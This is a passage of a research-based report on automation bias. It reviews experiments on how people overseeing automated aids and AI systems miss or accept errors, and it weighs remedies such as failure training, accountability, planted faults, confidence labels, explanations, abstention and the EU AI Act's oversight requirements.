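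The training made a large difference to how students handled the first missed alarm, but not the second. By then, most students in the other group had been caught out by the first one and seem to have learned the same lesson from it. Including failures in training is therefore most useful where the first real failure could be a disaster. The percentages come from groups of about ten people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

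The training did not reduce commission errors. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked the earlier faults more thoroughly, with an average verification score of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for those who followed it. But experiencing missed alarms in training had not made students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Trainers would need to include every kind of failure they want people to catch.

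This kind of training may add little to the time people spend checking. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported that in the life-support experiment with 88 students, one early wrong diagnosis led people to check more for the rest of the session, but the extra checking did not take significantly more time. However, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after the wrong one. Students who doubted a diagnosis in this task could find out whether it was right by opening a few readings. Where checking is harder, the same loss of trust could lead people to reject correct output.

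### Making people answerable for accuracy

People who shared the job with a partner kept monitoring when they expected individual feedback. Accountability may also help people who work alone with a machine, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other goals did not reduce these errors. Holding reviewers accountable for how many cases they clear in an hour, for example, gives them a reason to check less.

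*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar test, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable.

By contrast, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect in the simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues. The announcement may have added little because pilots already know they will have to answer for a crash. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only by sorting the pilots afterwards, so it may just show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable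 and check more.

Giving people a stake in the result could also make them check it more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Four studies that found no such bias all used specialists on tasks suited to their work. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias in earlier studies. But the specialists also knew more about the task, which may explain some of the difference, and the radiologists and pilots who followed wrong outputs show that expertise and a professional stake are not enough to prevent the bias.

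Accountability is easier to announce than to put into practice, because someone has to find out whether each decision was right. If the organisation finds this out only for decisions that depart from the system's advice, reviewers will find it safer to agree with the system.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Designers can ask people for their own decision before showing them the system's answer, so that they cannot rely on it when they first decide. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a problem before they can adopt someone else's answer.

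Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose ways to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some people had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so users may resist the versions that work best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the designs may do less for the people they are meant to help, who would otherwise accept suggestions without thinking.

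A worker who decides before seeing the system's answer must still choose between the two answers when they disagree. Suppose the worker is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no decisions and the system in 95 percent, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree 23 times, with the worker right in four and the system right in 19. These disagreements reveal four of the system's five errors, but a worker who always keeps their own answer will also reject 19 correct answers from the system.

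People tend to keep their own answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to answer personal finance questions before seeing an AI's advice, which was always correct. Later in the session, self-described experts who received advice on every question and had started with a wrong answer accepted the advice only 41 percent of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much of this resistance came from committing to an answer first.

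Time is the larger drawback of having people make every decision before they see the system's output. They do the whole job themselves, so the system saves no work, although it may still improve accuracy. This can be worthwhile for mammograms, since hospitals often pay for two readings anyway, and second inspectors did not slack off when they could not see a colleague's marks. For routine work, an organisation could hide the output in a random sample of cases. Comparing people's answers with the system's would then show how often the system is wrong, but it would not make people check the remaining cases more carefully.

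### Planting known faults

An inspector who works after a very good robot may go hours without finding a missed defect. In the earlier example, the robot left 933 boards unmarked, and only two of them were defective. If a supervisor removes the marks from nine of the 18 defective boards that the robot caught, the unmarked pile contains 11 defects in 942 boards. The inspector will then come across a defect in about one of every 86 boards instead of about one of every 470. The supervisor knows which nine boards had their marks removed, so none of them can leave the factory by accident.

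Airport security has long used a version of this method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, supports the principle. People missed far more targets when targets were rare, and several attempts to change this failed. They did better when the search was interrupted by short practice periods in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right, and the improvement carried over to the periods when targets were rare. Telling people whether they were right is probably essential, because otherwise someone who overlooks a planted fault learns nothing from it.

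Planted faults also let a supervisor estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted faults, their estimated detection rate is 60 percent. If they also find 12 real faults, there were probably about 20, so about eight remain. The estimate is rough, because the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. It also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Removing the marks from boards with real defects reduces that problem more than inventing faults does, although the defects a robot misses may still be harder to see than those it catches.

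Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people miss rare targets because they become less willing to report one, not because they become worse at telling a target from its surroundings. The method reverses this reluctance, so it makes people more willing to report everything, including harmless scratches. It may also leave them believing that the system is worse than it is.

### Why general distrust is no remedy

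If overtrust reduces checking, an organisation might simply tell its staff to trust the system less. But like the sceptics who checked emissions figures, staff who become more suspicious of every output will also reject more of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let e be the system's error rate. A warning raises the share of wrong outputs that people catch by a, and the share of correct outputs that they reject by b. If an uncaught error costs L and rejecting a correct output costs K, the warning is worthwhile only when:

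e × a × L > (1 − e) × b × K

If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and a warning raises both the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers rejected by ten percentage points, people will catch five more errors and reject 95 more correct answers per 1,000 outputs. The warning is then worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may be true of a cracked aircraft part, but it is unlikely for a spelling suggestion. For the same reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, recommends measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

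Rejecting a good aid can also be dangerous. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. The students followed an aid's advice 71 percent of the time, although it was right 87 percent of the time. When they followed it, the ships passed more than twice as far apart as when they did not. Advice to turn right and pass behind the other ship agreed with the navigation rules they had learned, and they usually accepted it, but they accepted only 63 percent of recommendations to turn left. Students may have rejected the advice more often in difficult situations, so the difference in distance could overstate the harm of rejecting it. Still, a warning against overtrust would have been the wrong measure for these students.

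The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible measure against automation bias. Even when their expectations are accurate on average, users also need to know which outputs to doubt, and designers have tried to include that information in the output itself.

### Stated confidence and explanations

Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer has time to check half of its outputs. A reviewer who picks outputs at random will, on average, check half of the errors. Now suppose the system labels half of its outputs as 99 percent certain and the rest as 81 percent certain, and both figures are accurate. A reviewer who checks only the less certain half will check 95 percent of the errors with the same effort.

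Pharmer and colleagues found no such benefit in practice. In one of their experiments with the ship task, half of the participants saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. This did not improve their compliance or the safety of their manoeuvres. Participants followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more errors and they trusted it less. They may already have sensed which recommendations were doubtful, and so learned little new from the confidence ratings.

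Explaining the aid beforehand seemed to help more. In their other experiment, 72 students learned which factors the aid considered, including the navigation rules. They followed it more often than the students in the earlier study had, and their ships were safer. But the researchers had also changed the aid, because the earlier version did not take the navigation rules into account. Students may have accepted more advice because more of it agreed with the rules. Other differences between the two studies' groups could also have contributed.

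Explaining an automated aid's output had little effect in an experiment reported in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, 128 people had to work out which of six ships on a screen was following or chasing their own. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half of the participants also saw a statement explaining the choice. The aid made people faster and more accurate, though they still did worse than they could have, and the statement had limited effects on every aspect of performance. Patton and colleagues point out that users may not attend to explanations, especially when reading them competes with a demanding task, and participants here had to remember how six ships had moved over many turns.

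Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether these are right or wrong, as in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Teams with explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the soldier-detection task, explaining why an aid might err had a similar effect on acceptance.

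According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce overreliance when they make verifying the output easier than solving the task alone. For example, an AI that extracts a figure from a company report could highlight the table cell it came from, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the AI used the wrong year. A paragraph on why the figure is plausible gives the reviewer more to read but nothing to check the figure against. Because useful explanations work by making checks easier, their value should show up in how many errors people catch, not in how well people say they understand the system.

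### Withholding some answers

A system can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose 10 of its 100 answers are wrong and it withholds 20, including six of the wrong ones. People then have to work out those 20 themselves, but only four of the remaining 80 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent. The system could not identify those four as doubtful. Because errors are now rarer, people also see longer runs of correct answers, which make them stop checking.

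Wolczynski and colleagues studied how an AI's abstaining on some decisions affects people's willingness to accept its advice on others. In their experiment, 455 people each made eight financial decisions. Some received AI advice every time. Others were told that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had actually chosen those two at random. They then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

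| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The increase among self-rated experts came mostly from avoiding a decline. Among those whose first answers were wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57 to 41 percent when it always advised, but rose from 61 to 67 percent when it sometimes abstained. The drop among other people was not statistically significant. People's opinion of their own expertise predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

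The researchers attribute the effect to mental burden, because self-rated experts found an AI that sometimes did not intervene less tiring. But they estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about two percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. They also measured burden after the decisions, so people who had accepted more advice might have remembered the task as easier.

These results concern whether people accepted the advice, not whether they checked it. All the advice was correct, so accepting it could do no harm. If some of it had been wrong, the same greater readiness to accept it could have led to more commission errors. Abstention may therefore be a good remedy for experts who ignore a reliable system, but this experiment could not show whether it helps people catch errors.

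### Awareness and the law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

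The closest test of awareness is the flight simulation in which Skitka compared individuals with two-person crews. Each individual or crew received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. The rest also had to verify, and were taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

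| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

Training that combined teaching about the errors with an order to verify reduced commission errors by about a third. The order alone had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction. None of the training reduced omission errors. This fits the life-support results, in which most students were unprepared for the first missed alarm despite a general warning. A prompt can remind people to check an instruction on the screen, but when the aid misses an event, there is no instruction to attach a prompt to.

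The added effect of awareness is less certain than Skitka's report suggests. The report describes the difference between the two groups that had to verify as statistically significant. But a simple comparison using its averages and spreads, with 32 crews or individuals in each group, gives a p-value of about .14, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between the first and last rows is much stronger. No group learned about the errors without also having to verify, so the experiment cannot show that awareness works alone. Even the best-trained group followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

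A provider could therefore tell users about automation bias, as Article 14 calls for, and see little improvement in how many errors they catch. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so it leaves open how to determine whether users are catching more errors. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, it also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This keeps each person from relying on the other. But both still know that the system proposed the match, and separate verification doesn't find matches that the system failed to report.
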